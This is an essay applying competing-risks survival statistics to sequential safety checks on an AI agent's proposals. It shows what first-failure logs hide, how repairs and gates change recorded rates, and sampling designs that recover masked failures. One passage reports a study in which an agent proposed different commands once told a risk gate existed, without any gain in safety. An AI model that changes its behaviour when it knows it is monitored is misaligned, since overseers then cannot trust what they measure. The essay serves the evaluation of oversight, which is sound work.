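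The worst error was a count of 932 objects that should have been 220. Both methods used the same list of definitions, which had the catalogue's status codes wrong. The second calculation could have revealed a programming mistake in the first, but not this error.

Rovai then showed such code to three language models and asked them to write an independent check. Of the 75 checks they produced, 72 repeated the faulty count. For 30 of the 75, the request had included the catalogue's definitions of its codes, and 29 of those checks still repeated the faulty count.

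## What first-failure records can and cannot reveal

Yang could measure how much the judges' mistakes overlapped because every judge saw every action. The airline has only its log, which shows that check A stopped 180 of the 1,000 proposals, B stopped 80, C stopped 40 and 700 went ahead. An analyst can't infer from those four counts alone how much the checks' mistakes overlap.

With three checks, a proposal can have any of eight combinations of verdicts. The shares of proposals with each combination add up to 100%, so seven of them determine the eighth. In general, J checks have 2^J − 1 unknown shares. A log kept in one fixed order gives only J numbers, one recorded rate per check, because the share that passes everything is whatever remains. The airline's log therefore gives three numbers, four fewer than the seven needed to determine all the shares.

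The log leaves four numbers unknown. It gives exact counts for the 700 proposals with no failures and the 40 that fail only C. The 80 proposals that fail B first could divide in any way between those that fail only B and those that would also fail C, which leaves one number unknown. The 180 that fail A first could divide in any way among four combinations of failures, which leaves three more.

The shortfall grows quickly with the number of checks. For a sequence as long as *VReAct*'s eleven plan gates, a first-failure record would supply 11 of the 2,047 numbers needed to specify the joint distribution of pass/fail outcomes.

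### Different agents with the same log

Very different agents could have produced the airline's log. For one possible agent, no proposal fails more than one check. For a second, failing one check doesn't change the chance of failing another. For a third, any proposal that fails one check would also fail every later one. The last column shows the airline's actual agent.

| Per 1,000 proposals | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Earlier failures fail everything later | Actual agent |
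|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logged under A, B, C | 180, 80, 40 | 180, 80, 40 | 180, 80, 40 | 180, 80, 40 |
| Would fail A | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Would fail B | 80 | 98 | 260 | 160 |
| Would fail C | 40 | 54 | 300 | 130 |
| Would fail only A | 180 | 154 | 0 | 60 |
| Would fail only B | 80 | 76 | 0 | 50 |
| Would fail only C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

These differences affect which checks the airline can safely switch off. If no proposal would fail more than one check, switching off A would let 180 bad proposals through. If every proposal that fails one check would also fail all later checks, the airline could switch off both A and B, and C would still catch all 300. The airline cannot determine from the log which of these situations it is in.

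The log establishes only the quantities that are the same for every agent in the table, including A's underlying rate, C's sole-failure rate, and the effect of removing checks from the end of the sequence. Without C, 40 more proposals would go ahead, and without B and C, 120 more would.

The second column is an instance of a general theorem: no matter how the risks depend on one another, some set of independent risks would produce exactly the same crude probabilities. Lindqvist credits Cox with noticing this for two causes of failure in 1959 and Tsiatis with the general case in 1975.

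The version for checks has a short proof. Any first-failure log gives a conditional rate h_j for each check j. Hypothetical items that fail each check j with probability h_j, independently of the other checks, would have the same conditional rates as the log. By the product rule, their recorded rates would match too, so they would reproduce the whole log.

A model that assumes independent risks can always be made to fit first-failure data, so a good fit does not show that the risks are independent. Tsiatis noted that researchers often assumed independence and were satisfied when the resulting model fit the data well. In Tsiatis's example with two invented diseases, 61% of animals would survive to age 5 if the first disease were the only risk, but an error-free calculation that assumes independence gives 17%.

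The data can't show how strong the dependence is, either. *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model* (2022) cites a proof by Wang that two models with different degrees of dependence can produce identical data. The last two columns of the table are such a pair.

Crowder (2002) describes the prevailing view that nobody can assess independence from competing risks data, even with arbitrarily large samples, but points to a 1996 result that allows a test when events happen at separate steps instead of in continuous time. Alghamdi (2008), in *Discrete Lifetime Data*, explains that the test relies on several causes striking at the same recorded moment, with the researchers noting all of them. If joint failures are more or less common than independence predicts, no independent model will fit. The test cannot be applied to the airline's pipeline because each step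 has only one check, so the log never shows two checks failing together.

### The range that the log allows

The log does rule out some possibilities. At least 80 proposals would fail B, because B stopped 80. At most 260 would, because the only other candidates are the 180 that A stopped, and the 740 remaining proposals all passed B. For any check j, if d_j items are logged as failing it and E_j items stopped earlier, the number w_j that would fail it satisfies

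d_j ≤ w_j ≤ d_j + E_j

This gives exactly 180 for A, 80 to 260 for B, and 40 to 300 for C. The log alone can't narrow these ranges, because the first and third agents in the table have the values at the two ends.

Peterson published the equivalent bounds for survival data in 1976. *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer* (Honoré and Lleras-Muney, 2004) explains them with an example. If 15% of people have died of cardiovascular disease by age 60 and 10% have died of cancer, then without cardiovascular disease between 10% and 25% would have died of cancer by that age. The share would be 10% if none of the people who died of cardiovascular disease would otherwise have died of cancer by 60, and 25% if all of them would.

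Bedford and Meilijson (1997), in *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables*, found that Peterson's upper bound is slightly too high when events happen at separate steps, because it wrongly counts people who died of another cause at the step in question. The correction makes no difference to a pipeline, since only check B can stop an item at B's step.

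The width of each range is E_j, the number of items stopped earlier, which never decreases along the sequence. This is a drawback of running cheap checks first. The airline puts its harm check last to save money, so it has the least information about the failures it probably cares about most.

Learning how many proposals would fail one check doesn't necessarily narrow the range for another. If the airline learned that exactly 130 proposals would fail C, B's range would still be 80 to 260, because the log is consistent with any total in B's range combined with any total in C's range. Bedford and Meilijson proved the corresponding result for two lifetimes.

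Knowing how many proposals would fail each check still wouldn't determine how many would fail more than one. Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom (2013), in *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models*, report that in the general two-risk case, researchers can't recover the joint distribution of the event times even if they already know the distribution of each one separately. Likewise, if the airline knew all three totals (180, 160 and 130) as well as its log, the number of proposals that fail only B, and so would get through if the airline switched B off, could still be anything from 0 to 80.

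The ranges are often too wide to compare two models. In the earlier example of two models that each break policy in 20% of proposals, A stopped 100 of the first model's 1,000 proposals and B stopped 180. For the second model, A stopped 500 and B stopped 100. Given the log, the first model's underlying rate could be anywhere from 18% to 28%, and the second's anywhere from 10% to 60%. Honoré and Lleras-Muney had the same difficulty with US deaths in 1970 and 2000. Their bounds were so wide that they couldn't say whether cancer survival had improved.

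Even a wide range can be enough to tell whether a rate exceeds a threshold. If the airline had promised that no more than 5% of proposals would break policy, B's recorded rate of 8.0% would show that the airline had broken its promise, however many more violations went unrecorded because proposals failed A first.

### Limiting the dependence

The extremes of the range hold only for rather odd agents, so an analyst may want to exclude them, which requires an assumption about the proposals that B never checked. The mildest such assumption is that proposals rejected by A are at least as likely to fail B as those that A passed. This raises the bottom of B's range from 80 to 98 and leaves the top at 260. The assumption would be wrong for checks that catch opposite mistakes, such as wrongly refusing and wrongly granting a refund.

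Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent Competing Risks and Summary Survival Curves*, express the assumption as a single ratio, the risk of death at a given moment for patients who have already left the study divided by the risk for those still under observation. A ratio of 1 gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate, and letting the ratio fall to zero or rise without limit gives Peterson's bounds. Values between these extremes represent possible degrees of dependence.

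Slud and Rubinstein applied this to 167 patients in a prostate cancer trial who had died of cardiovascular causes. Heart attacks killed 113, and they treated the other 54 deaths, from stroke or pulmonary embolism, as censoring. The Kaplan–Meier method estimated that 31.0% of patients would not have died of a heart attack by 51 months. Peterson's bounds were 17.4% and 43.1%. Assuming that the ratio stayed between one half and two narrowed the range to 25.7% to 35.8%. At four months, when few patients had died of other causes, even Peterson's bounds were close together, at 86.2% and 89.8%.

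A similar ratio gives a usable formula for checks. Suppose items stopped before check j would fail it at r times the rate of those that reached it. The number that would fail it is then

w_j = d_j + r × h_j × E_j

For B, h_j is 80/820 and E_j is 180, so each unit of r adds about 17.6 proposals to the recorded 80. For C, h_j is 40/740 and E_j is 260, so each unit of r adds about 14.1 proposals.

| r | Would fail B | Would fail C |
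|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 1 | 98 | 54 |
| 2 | 115 | 68 |
| 3 | 133 | 82 |
| 5 | 168 | 110 |
| Highest possible | 260 (r = 10.25) | 300 (r = 18.5) |

The true totals correspond to r = 4.6 for B and r = 6.4 for C. The value for B gives 160 after allowing for rounding in r. The ratio r has a maximum because the number of failures among stopped items cannot exceed the number of stopped items. For C, the ratio is an average over items stopped at A and items stopped at B, and the two groups may differ.

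Choosing a range for r takes some knowledge of the checks. Lindqvist defends using such knowledge even though the data can't test it, and gives the example of a crew that services machine parts before they break. Assuming independence there would imply that critical failures would be no more frequent if the crew stopped work. That is absurd, because the crew acts on signs of trouble. Similarly, a developer who knows that results on both A and B get worse when an agent misreads the request has a reason to expect r to be well above 1. Measured overlap between similar checks, like Yang's counts for rules and judges, is a better guide than intuition.

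Translating r into a proportion may help. At r = 5, 88 of A's 180 rejects, or nearly half, would also break the airline's policy. An engineer who has read some rejected proposals can probably judge whether that proportion is believable more easily than whether a ratio of 5 is.

A few pipelines justify the much stronger assumption that checks are interchangeable, as in Han's model of repeated verifiers. This holds when one judge model reviews the same answer several times. Every review then has the same underlying rate as the first, which the log records directly. In Han's example, the log attributes only 17 of 1,000 bad answers to the fifth check, which would catch 700 if it ran first. All the missing numbers can be worked out under this assumption, because only the number of failed checks matters, leaving J unknown shares for J checks.

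The airline's log is also compatible with interchangeable checks, each with 180 failures. But there is no reason to think that a format rule, a fare policy and a harm judge are interchangeable, and the log supports that assumption no better than it supports independence.

### What the items' characteristics add

A log usually records more than the name of the failed check. It might include the customer's language, the tool the agent called or the length of the request. In survival analysis, such details can sometimes resolve the non-identifiability that Cox and Tsiatis proved. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) establishes conditions under which they do.

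Heckman and Taber outline the proof for two risks in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*. At the start of a study, neither disease has killed anyone yet, so comparing the recorded death rates of different kinds of patient shows how their characteristics affect each disease. They then compare patients who cover every combination of sizes of the two effects, which shows how the diseases depend on each other. Finally, patients whose characteristics make one disease practically impossible show how the other develops without competition.

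The proof needs strong conditions. In its main version, each characteristic multiplies the hazard of a disease by a fixed factor, and the hidden link between the diseases is the same for everyone. The factors for the two diseases must cover every combination of values from almost zero to arbitrarily large. Abbring and Van den Berg relaxed these conditions in *The identifiability of the mixed proportional hazards competing risks model*. According to Honoré and Lleras-Muney, that paper replaced the need for an unlimited range with other assumptions. They also point out that both proofs rely on exact times of death, while many datasets group the times, and that death certificates record categories such as race and marital status.

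A handful of checks is even further from meeting these conditions. The proof starts at a moment when nothing has been removed, but A has already finished by the time B receives its first proposal. Each check also acts at a single step, so there is no curve over time that could be used to separate a characteristic's effect from that of selection. The details in the log are also mostly categorical. The theorem therefore does not justify estimating B's underlying rate from the airline's log.

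The last step of the proof has a modest counterpart. If A stops very few proposals of one kind, such as simple seat changes, then B's conditional rate for that kind must be close to its underlying rate. This doesn't show how B would judge the cancellations that A rejected.

Splitting the log into categories doesn't narrow the overall range either, because the widths for the categories add up to the original width. But it can improve an estimate that assumes independence. Suppose 600 of the airline's requests are simple and 400 are complicated:

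| | Simple | Complicated | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proposals | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Stopped at A | 30 | 150 | 180 |
| Reach B | 570 | 250 | 820 |
| Stopped at B | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Would fail B, if independent within the category | 21 | 96 | 117 |

Assuming independence only within each kind of request gives 117 policy violations instead of 98. The difficulty of the request accounts for some of the dependence, and the rest remains hidden. This is equivalent to setting r at 2.1, which would be a sensible lower limit if the analyst expects any remaining dependence to be positive too. Slud and Rubinstein similarly suggest comparing the characteristics of patients who left a study with those of patients who stayed, to guess at limits for the ratio.

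Slud and Rubinstein were not very concerned about ignoring such groups. In invented populations, they found that the Kaplan–Meier method went badly wrong only when censoring was heavy and closely related to the risk of death. In one case, with two thirds of patients censored and the most vulnerable groups censored most often, it estimated 31% survival when the true figure was 20%. Their finding is less reassuring for safety checks, partly because they judged the error in survival rather than in failure. For check B, the share that would pass is 84.0% in truth and 90.2% under independence. Those figures look reasonably close, but the matching failure rates are 16.0% and 9.8%, so assuming independence misses more than a third of the failures.

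Another kind of assumption, which economists call an exclusion restriction, is that some factor affects one risk but not the other. *Identifiability and estimation of the competing risks model under exclusion restrictions* (2023) proves that such restrictions can identify a general class of competing risks models. For checks, they can at least narrow the range. Suppose the airline runs the same agent on a second website, where it is allowed to use more tools. There A stops only 50 of 1,000 proposals and B stops 140, so between 140 and 190 would fail B. If the agent breaks policy equally often on both sites, the number that would fail B must lie in both ranges, so the original range of 80 to 260 narrows to 140 to 190.

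An advantage of this assumption is that the logs could disprove it by giving two ranges that don't overlap. Overlapping ranges don't prove it, however. It could still be false, because an agent with more tools may attempt more ambitious changes and break policy more often.

Honoré and Lleras-Muney show how informative an assumption about a characteristic can be. They used the calendar year as the characteristic and assumed that medical progress multiplied everyone's potential time until death from cancer by one factor and from cardiovascular disease by another. Without assuming that the two diseases were independent, they found that data for ages 45 to 80 implied an increase in time until death from cancer of about 10% for men and 15% to 20% for women between 1970 and 2000. When they also assumed independence, the estimated increases were only 2% to 9%, depending on the group.

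The bounds on these factors were typically about 0.003 wide, whereas the bounds without assumptions didn't even show the direction of change. The extra precision came from assuming that progress acted as a constant factor, so the results are only as credible as that assumption. Some researchers try to learn only the direction. Lo and Wilke (2017), in *Identifiability of the Sign of Covariate Effects in the Competing Risks Model*, study whether a characteristic raises or lowers a risk, and *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) describes a method whose bounds often show the direction. Without further assumptions, a log of checks can't reliably show even that. In the earlier example of an agent working in two languages, the recorded rates differed although the agent broke policy equally often in both.

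### Reporting a range

Economists call it partial identification when data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a range but not to a single value. The approach remains in use, for example in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (2026). A developer can follow it by publishing the recorded rate, the range that the log allows and any narrower range, with the assumption behind each. For the airline:

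| What the airline assumes | Would fail B | Would fail C |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing about rejected proposals | 8.0%–26.0% | 4.0%–30.0% |
| Rejected proposals are at least as likely to fail (r ≥ 1) | 9.8%–26.0% | 5.4%–30.0% |
| r is between 1 and 5 | 9.8%–16.8% | 5.4%–11.0% |

The last row is the most informative but the least safe. It includes B's true rate of 16.0% but misses C's true rate of 13.0%, because r for C is 6.4, which is outside the row's limit. Slud and Rubinstein suspected that analysts assume independence partly because Peterson's bounds are usually too broad to be useful, and a narrow limit on r can be tempting for the same reason. A developer gains nothing by choosing the limit after seeing which range looks best.

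Working backwards from a decision is sometimes better. Suppose the airline will concentrate on policy training if more proposals break policy than fail A. B's total would have to exceed 180, so more than 100 of A's 180 rejects would have to fail B as well, which corresponds to an r of about 5.7. The airline can then ask whether more than 56% of the proposals A rejected could plausibly break policy, without settling on a value for r.

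The ranges in the table treat the 1,000 proposals as everything the agent will ever do. If they are a random sample, the ends of each range are uncertain too. With ordinary 95% margins, B's range of 8.0% to 26.0% becomes roughly 6.3% to 28.7%. With 100,000 proposals and the same proportions, it would be 7.8% to 26.3%. A larger sample removes most of the added uncertainty, but the range stays at least 18 points wide however many proposals the airline collects, because A hides B's result for the same share of them. Even with strong assumptions, more data may not be enough. Heckman and Taber describe a model that is identified in theory but that no method can estimate consistently.

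A larger sample can make an analyst who wrongly assumes independence more confident in a wrong estimate. Suppose the true rate for B is 16.0%. With 1,000 proposals, the analyst's estimate is 9.8%, with a margin of error from 7.7% to 11.8%. With 100,000 proposals, the margin narrows to between 9.6% and 10.0%.

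## What happens to the profile when one cause of failure is fixed

In 1760 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated how much longer people would live if nobody died of smallpox, in order to promote inoculation. Seal (1977), in *Multiple decrements or competing risks*, traces the subject back to this calculation. The airline asks the same kind of question when it asks how many more proposals would go ahead if its agent stopped failing check A.

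Bernoulli's memoir is available in English as *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004). He started from a table by Edmond Halley, which gave the number of people alive at each age but not the causes of death. He assumed that there were 1,300 births, and that each year smallpox infects one in eight of the people who haven't had it and kills one in eight of those it infects.

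Under these assumptions, 17 children die of smallpox in their first year and 283 die of other causes. Without smallpox, 1,017 would reach their first birthday instead of 1,000. Other diseases kill 133 of the 1,000 in the second year. The same proportion of 1,017 is 135, which leaves 882. Bernoulli continued the calculation up to age 25, which 644 children would reach without smallpox, compared with 565 in Halley's table. The average lifespan would rise from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months.

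Eliminating smallpox would save fewer children than smallpox kills. By age 24, smallpox has killed 98.3 of the 1,300 children, but without it only 79.7 more would be alive, because the other 18.6 would have died of something else.

Bernoulli assumed that the children spared from smallpox would die of other diseases at the same rate as everyone else. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, call this independence his key assumption and mention recent evidence that it needs modification. People objected during the smallpox controversy that removing one cause would change the others, and according to Seal, German actuaries revived the objection a century later. Demographers still assume independence. *The decline of 'Deaths of Despair' in Italy*, for example, calculates the gain in life expectancy by setting deaths from one cause to zero and leaving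 the rates for the others unchanged.

The mathematician Jean d'Alembert soon devised a more general method for any cause of death. For the airline, this means removing A and applying the conditional rates of B and C to all 1,000 proposals. The estimate is that B would stop 98 and C would stop 49, so about 854 would go ahead. That is a gain of 154, but the true gain is 60.

### Repairing the failures of A

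Suppose the developers repair the agent so that it never fails A, and nothing else about its proposals changes.

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logged under A | 180 | 0 |
| Logged under B | 80 | 160 |
| Logged under C | 40 | 80 |
| Go ahead | 700 | 760 |

Of the 180 proposals that A used to stop, only 60 had no other fault. Another 80 also broke the airline's policy, so B now stops them, and C stops the remaining 40.

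On a dashboard, this successful repair would look like two regressions because recorded policy and harm failures have both doubled, even though the agent breaks policy and proposes harmful actions exactly as often as before. A team that trusted the dashboard might undo the repair. Switching to conditional rates wouldn't remove the false alarm, since B's rises from 9.8% to 16.0% and C's from 5.4% to 9.5%.

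*What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated* (Keyfitz, 1977) describes the same pattern in deaths. A cure for cancer would at first prevent as many deaths as cancer now causes, but deaths from other causes would soon rise, and the long-term effect would be relatively small.

Repairing one cause of failure raises the pass rate by the corresponding check's sole-failure rate, because a stopped proposal goes ahead only if the repaired fault was its only one. The check's recorded rate is at least as high as its sole-failure rate, so it sets an upper limit on the gain. The two rates are equal for C, which runs last.

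### Repairing several causes

The gains from fixing each cause separately do not add up to the gain from fixing them together. Fixing several causes lets through every proposal whose faults are all among those fixed, including those that no single fix would let through.

| Causes repaired | Additional proposals that go ahead | Sum of the separate gains |
|---|---:|---:|
| A and B | 170 | 110 |
| A and C | 140 | 100 |
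| B and C | 120 | 90 |
| A, B and C | 300 | 150 |

The order of repairs therefore affects how valuable each one seems. If the developers repair A, then B, then C, the gains are 60, 110 and 130. If they repair C, then B, then A, the gains are 40, 80 and 180. The first repair gains only its sole-failure count, while the last gains its full underlying count. A manager comparing teams by these gains would tend to give too much credit to the team that finished last.

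Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they divide a disease among its risk factors. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes a method by Eide and Gefeller that removes the factors one at a time. In their example, smoking accounts for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together account for 51.2%, so dust adds 10.0 percentage points. Averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order gives shares that add up to the total. For the airline, the averages are 116.7 for A, 101.7 for B and 81.7 for C, the same as dividing each stopped proposal equally among the checks it fails. Averaging is a reasonable way to share credit, but it doesn't predict the effect of any particular repair.

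The rule also depends on every item having to pass every check. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied failed runs in which teams of AI agents had often tried several plans. A language model picked out a faulty step in each attempt and rewrote the plan or instruction there. The agents then continued from that point. *DoVer* found that several repairs could each rescue the same task. The gains from these repairs overlap, because the second adds nothing once the first has worked.

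They also found repairs that worked only in combination. In three cases, better instructions did not help until the developers had also given the web-browsing agent a way to scroll to the bottom of a page and fixed how it handled PDF files.

Repairing the step identified from the log succeeded in 17.6% of attempts on two harder sets of tasks, 27.5% on an easier set and 49.0% on mathematics problems. On the harder sets, about 60% of the attempts were inconclusive, often because the agents had not carried out the new instruction, so the low rates don't necessarily mean that the diagnoses were wrong.

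### Repairing a cause, removing a check and moving a check

A developer can make the failures logged under A fall in three ways, and they have different effects on what the airline lets through.

| Change | Go ahead | Go ahead despite an A fault | Logged under A | Logged under B | Logged under C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 700 | 0 | 180 | 80 | 40 |
| Repair the agent | 760 | 0 | 0 | 160 | 80 |
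| Remove check A | 760 | 60 | – | 160 | 80 |
| Move check A to the end | 700 | 0 | 60 | 160 | 80 |

B and C have the same counts after all three changes, so the increase in their failures doesn't show which change the developer made. Repairing the agent and removing the check also give the same pass rate, but removing the check lets 60 badly formatted or unauthorised proposals through. A team with a pass-rate target could meet it by doing either.

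If the airline runs A last, it can see before attempting a repair that the repair would gain it 60 proposals. But it then has to run B on 1,000 proposals instead of 820, and C on 840 instead of 740.

### When a repair changes the other verdicts

The figures for the repair assume that it leaves every other would-fail verdict unchanged. This is a stronger assumption for a repair than for moving a check, because a repair changes the agent itself. Suppose the agent often fails both A and B because it misreads the request. Teaching it to read requests more carefully might also correct the policy violation in half of the 60 proposals that fail A and B but not C. The repair would then release 90 proposals instead of 60, and B would log 130 failures instead of 160. A repair can also cause new failures, for example if a long new instruction about formats distracts the agent from the fare rules.

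Measles vaccination may be a medical example of a repair that helps more than expected. According to *Specifically Increased Rate of Infections in Children Post Measles*, child deaths fell after vaccination began by more than the number measles had caused directly. One explanation is that measles damages the immune system's memory of other infections. But Bendel and Matthes (2026), in *Why historical data matter for understanding the long-term effects of measles*, say researchers still disagree about how the virus affects mortality in the months and years after infection.

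*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured a side effect of this kind in an AI agent that runs commands on an isolated computer. A second model scores how risky each proposed command is, and a gate ends the run if the score exceeds a threshold. The gate ended 153 of 400 runs when the prompt didn't announce it and 181 when it did. Harm occurred in 10 runs in each condition. The announcement therefore changed what the agent proposed without making it safer. The experiment can't show whether the agent responded to the meaning of the announcement or just to a different prompt.

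### What old logs show about a new gate

Zhao and colleagues mainly asked how much a developer can learn about a proposed gate from logs made before it was installed. In their invented example, an agent issues four commands, scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The existing system let all four run, but a gate with a threshold of 0.94 would act on the third. Even if the agent doesn't know about the gate and nothing else changes, the old logs can leave the new risk unresolved in three ways.

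No logged run ended with a stop, so the developer has to assume what would happen after one. In one log of 1,000 runs, Zhao and colleagues predicted a harm rate of 3.9% by assuming that a stopped run causes no further harm. The gate would stop 372 of these runs before any harm occurred. If about one in six of those later led to harm anyway, for example because somebody finished the task carelessly by hand, the rate would be about 10%.

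The gate might also refuse the command and let the agent try again. The old log can't show how the agent would respond to a refusal, because the agent never received one.

Finally, the log may record that a run caused harm but not when. Two models of an agent that causes harm in every run can then produce identical logs, even if the harm always comes from the second command in one model and the fourth in the other. A gate that stops the run at the third command would leave the harm rate at 100% in the first model and reduce it to zero in the second. If some runs cause harm early and others late, the new rate could be anything in between, and collecting more of the same records wouldn't narrow the range. Recording the step at which harm occurred would distinguish these cases. Using that step in a real log of 300 runs, Zhao and colleagues showed with 95% confidence that the new harm rate would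 be at most 6.4%. Without it, the upper limit was 15.9%.

Loosening a gate creates a similar problem. In another of their examples, the old gate blocks every action and the new one allows every action. The log doesn't record whether the agent was working from out-of-date information, which causes the damage, so the same log is compatible with a damage rate of 10% or 90% after the change. The airline would face this uncertainty if it removed check A, because it has never seen the effects of the actions that A blocked.

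Zhao and colleagues also used a log of 7,200 runs to test two gates that let the agent retry. They would approve a gate only if it kept harm to at most 25% and the agent succeeded on at least 37% of tasks.

| Harm rate | First gate | Second gate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Range allowed by the log | 24.4%–34.5% | 10.0%–45.1% |
| Log plus reruns of the blocked runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

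The log alone wasn't enough to decide either case, so the researchers restored the saved state of each run at the point where the gate would first have blocked it, and let the agent continue after a refusal. Based on the results, they rejected the first gate and approved the second, the same decisions they reached from live tests. Not counting the calls used to create the log, these reruns took 15% as many calls to the agent as testing both gates live.

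### Choosing a repair and judging its effect

In the airline's log, A has four and a half times as many failures as C, but repairing A would release only one and a half times as many proposals as repairing C. If repairing A took twice as much work, a team trying to raise the pass rate would do better to repair C. The log can't establish this, because the gain from repairing A could be anything from 0 to 180 proposals.

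The pass rate is also a poor guide to safety. Repairing C would let only 40 more proposals pass, but the agent would stop making all 130 of its harmful ones. Repairing A would leave those 130 and remove the failures that had been blocking some of them by accident. C would then be the only check stopping 80 harmful proposals instead of 40. If C missed one in ten, the number of harmful actions carried out would double from 4 to 8, even though the repair had worked perfectly. It would therefore make sense to test the harm check before repairing the format errors.

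A before-and-after comparison needs to allow for failures that the repair has uncovered. The old log was compatible with anywhere from 80 to 260 policy violations, so an increase in B's count to 160 is not evidence that the agent has become worse. A count of 200 would also fall within that range, although it would include 40 new violations in this example. For the same 1,000 requests, only a count above 260 would prove from the logs alone that policy compliance had declined. A fall in the number of proposals that go ahead would be a clearer warning, because a repair that leaves the other verdicts unchanged can't reduce that number. If the airline had run B on the proposals that A rejected before the repair, it would have expected a count of 160 and could have recognised 200 as a regression.

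## Recording designs that recover the hidden rates

The most complete way to find the failures missing from a log is to run all three checks on every proposal and wait for the last verdict before blocking anything. This takes 3,000 check runs per 1,000 proposals, compared with 2,560 now. Of the 440 extra runs, 260 are of C, and each of those requires a paid language model call. A developer whose checks are cheap to run doesn't need a more sophisticated design.

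When the checks are expensive, sampling items or reordering the checks can recover the same rates at lower cost. These designs require that the checks do not change the items.

### Sampling everything or only the rejects

Suppose the airline picks 200 proposals at random and runs every check on each of them. To estimate B's underlying rate, it counts each proposal as 1 if it fails B and 0 if it passes. If the true rate is p, such a number has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of m of them has a variance of p(1 − p)/m. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is the square root of that. For B it is

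√(0.16 × 0.84 / 200) = 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points. An estimate of 16% would therefore have a 95% range of about 11% to 21%.

Most of this effort is redundant because the log already contains B's verdicts on the roughly 164 of 200 proposals that would have passed A and gone on to B anyway. Only the other 36 or so add new verdicts.

Continue-after-failure sampling puts all the extra runs where verdicts are missing. With the logged figures filled in, the earlier split of B's underlying rate is

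underlying rate = 0.08 + 0.18 × f

where f, the share of A's rejects that would also fail B, is the only unknown. If the airline runs B on 90 of the 180 rejects, chosen at random, about 40 will fail. That puts f at 44.4% and the underlying rate at 16.0%, with a standard error of

0.18 × √(0.444 × 0.556 / 90) = 0.009

or 0.9 points. This is much cheaper because sampling error now affects only f, and f counts for less than a fifth of the total. The airline could match the 2.6 points of the random sample by testing just 12 of A's rejects. To reach 0.9 points by sampling everything, it would need about 1,500 proposals, which is more than it has.

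The 0.9-point error was calculated by treating the logged rates as exact and leaving out the finite-population correction, which adjusts for having tested a large part of a small group. With the correction, the error for these 1,000 proposals is 0.7 points. But if the airline wants the agent's long-run rate, the logged 8% and 18% are also estimates, and the error rises to 1.3 points. Testing all 180 rejects would only lower that to 1.2 points.

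The airline should choose the sample at random, before anyone has looked at the proposals, and run the remaining checks before the database changes. The proposals stay blocked whatever the later verdicts are. If the sampling rates differ, the analyst has to weight the results. For example, if the airline tests one in ten of A's rejects and half of B's, each tested proposal counts as ten if A rejected it and as two if B did.

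Running rejects through all the remaining checks also recovers the overlaps and the sole-failure rates. If half of A's rejects and half of B's go on to C, the error for C's underlying rate is 1.1 points, again treating the log as exact. If none of the 90 sampled rejects had failed B, the airline could still be 95% confident that at most about 3.3% of A's rejects would fail it, which would add no more than 0.6 points to B's recorded rate.

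### Precedents in databases, chip factories and reliability

*Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (Babu, Motwani and colleagues, 2004) describes a database system with continue-after-failure sampling built in. The system handles continuous streams of records, such as reports of data packets passing through internet routers. Each record goes through filters until one rejects it. The system selects each rejected record with a fixed probability, runs the remaining filters on it and stores one yes-or-no verdict per filter. It keeps only recent verdicts, such as the last 10,000, so that they reflect current traffic. A developer who updates an agent every few weeks has the same reason to discard old verdicts.

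The system stores verdicts because there are too many conditional rates to track. With n filters there are n × 2^(n−1) rates, one for each filter after each possible set of earlier filters, so three filters have 12 and eleven have 11,264. An analyst can calculate any of these rates from the stored verdicts when needed.

Babu and colleagues wanted to find the filter order that requires the least processing, which depends on how much the filters' rejections overlap. In one of their examples, all the filters but one reject the same 51% of records, and the remaining filter rejects the other 49%. Someone who knew only these rates would run the 49% filter last, because it rejects slightly fewer records. With eleven filters, the average record would then go through 5.9 of them. Running the 49% filter second would reduce that average to 1.49.

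They also tried versions that need fewer filter runs. One runs only the next filter on each selected record. This would work poorly for the airline, because it would never run C on A's rejects, which contain 60 of the 90 masked harm failures.

Chip makers can also either stop testing a chip at its first failure or continue. They usually stop, but for *Comparing Functional and Structural Tests*, a study at Agilent, Maxwell, Hartanto and Bentz ran every test on every chip. They wanted to see whether structural tests, which look for specific faults in the circuit, could replace functional tests, which exercise the chip as a product would and need more expensive equipment. Among the chips that passed basic electrical tests, 2,363 failed only structural tests, 100 failed only functional tests and 2,954 failed both.

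By the range rule, the functional tests would log 3,054 failures if they ran first and 100 if they ran last. A factory that ran them first and stopped testing each chip at its first failure might well have thought them indispensable. The 100 is a better guide to how many failing chips the factory would miss without them, though it also depends on which other tests remain. In the part of the chip that the scan tests (one kind of structural test) could reach, 87 chips failed a functional test but no scan test. Measuring the current each chip drew while idle caught 73 of these, and only the functional tests detected the other 14.

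Maxwell and colleagues then put some of the chips into working systems, and all 12 that had failed only the faster scan tests worked. The system tests may not have exercised their faults, so this doesn't prove the chips were sound, but it is a reason to examine some sole failures before relying on the count.

Some chip engineers continue testing after the first failure only when something goes wrong. In the online discussion *What does Silicon Test have to do with Yield Analysis?*, Chris Schuermyer recalls many defects that both the memory test and the logic test could detect, but that engineers at first saw in only one because testing stopped there. Another contributor suggests that, for a chip in constant production, it is easier to stop at the first failure until a bad batch arrives. If a developer did this with a safety log, they would have no overlap figures from normal periods for comparison.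 Always running every check on a small sample avoids this problem. Electronic Design describes a similar safeguard in a wafer-testing method from the company ams, which skips tests that chips are unlikely to fail but still runs them on a sample to verify that assumption.

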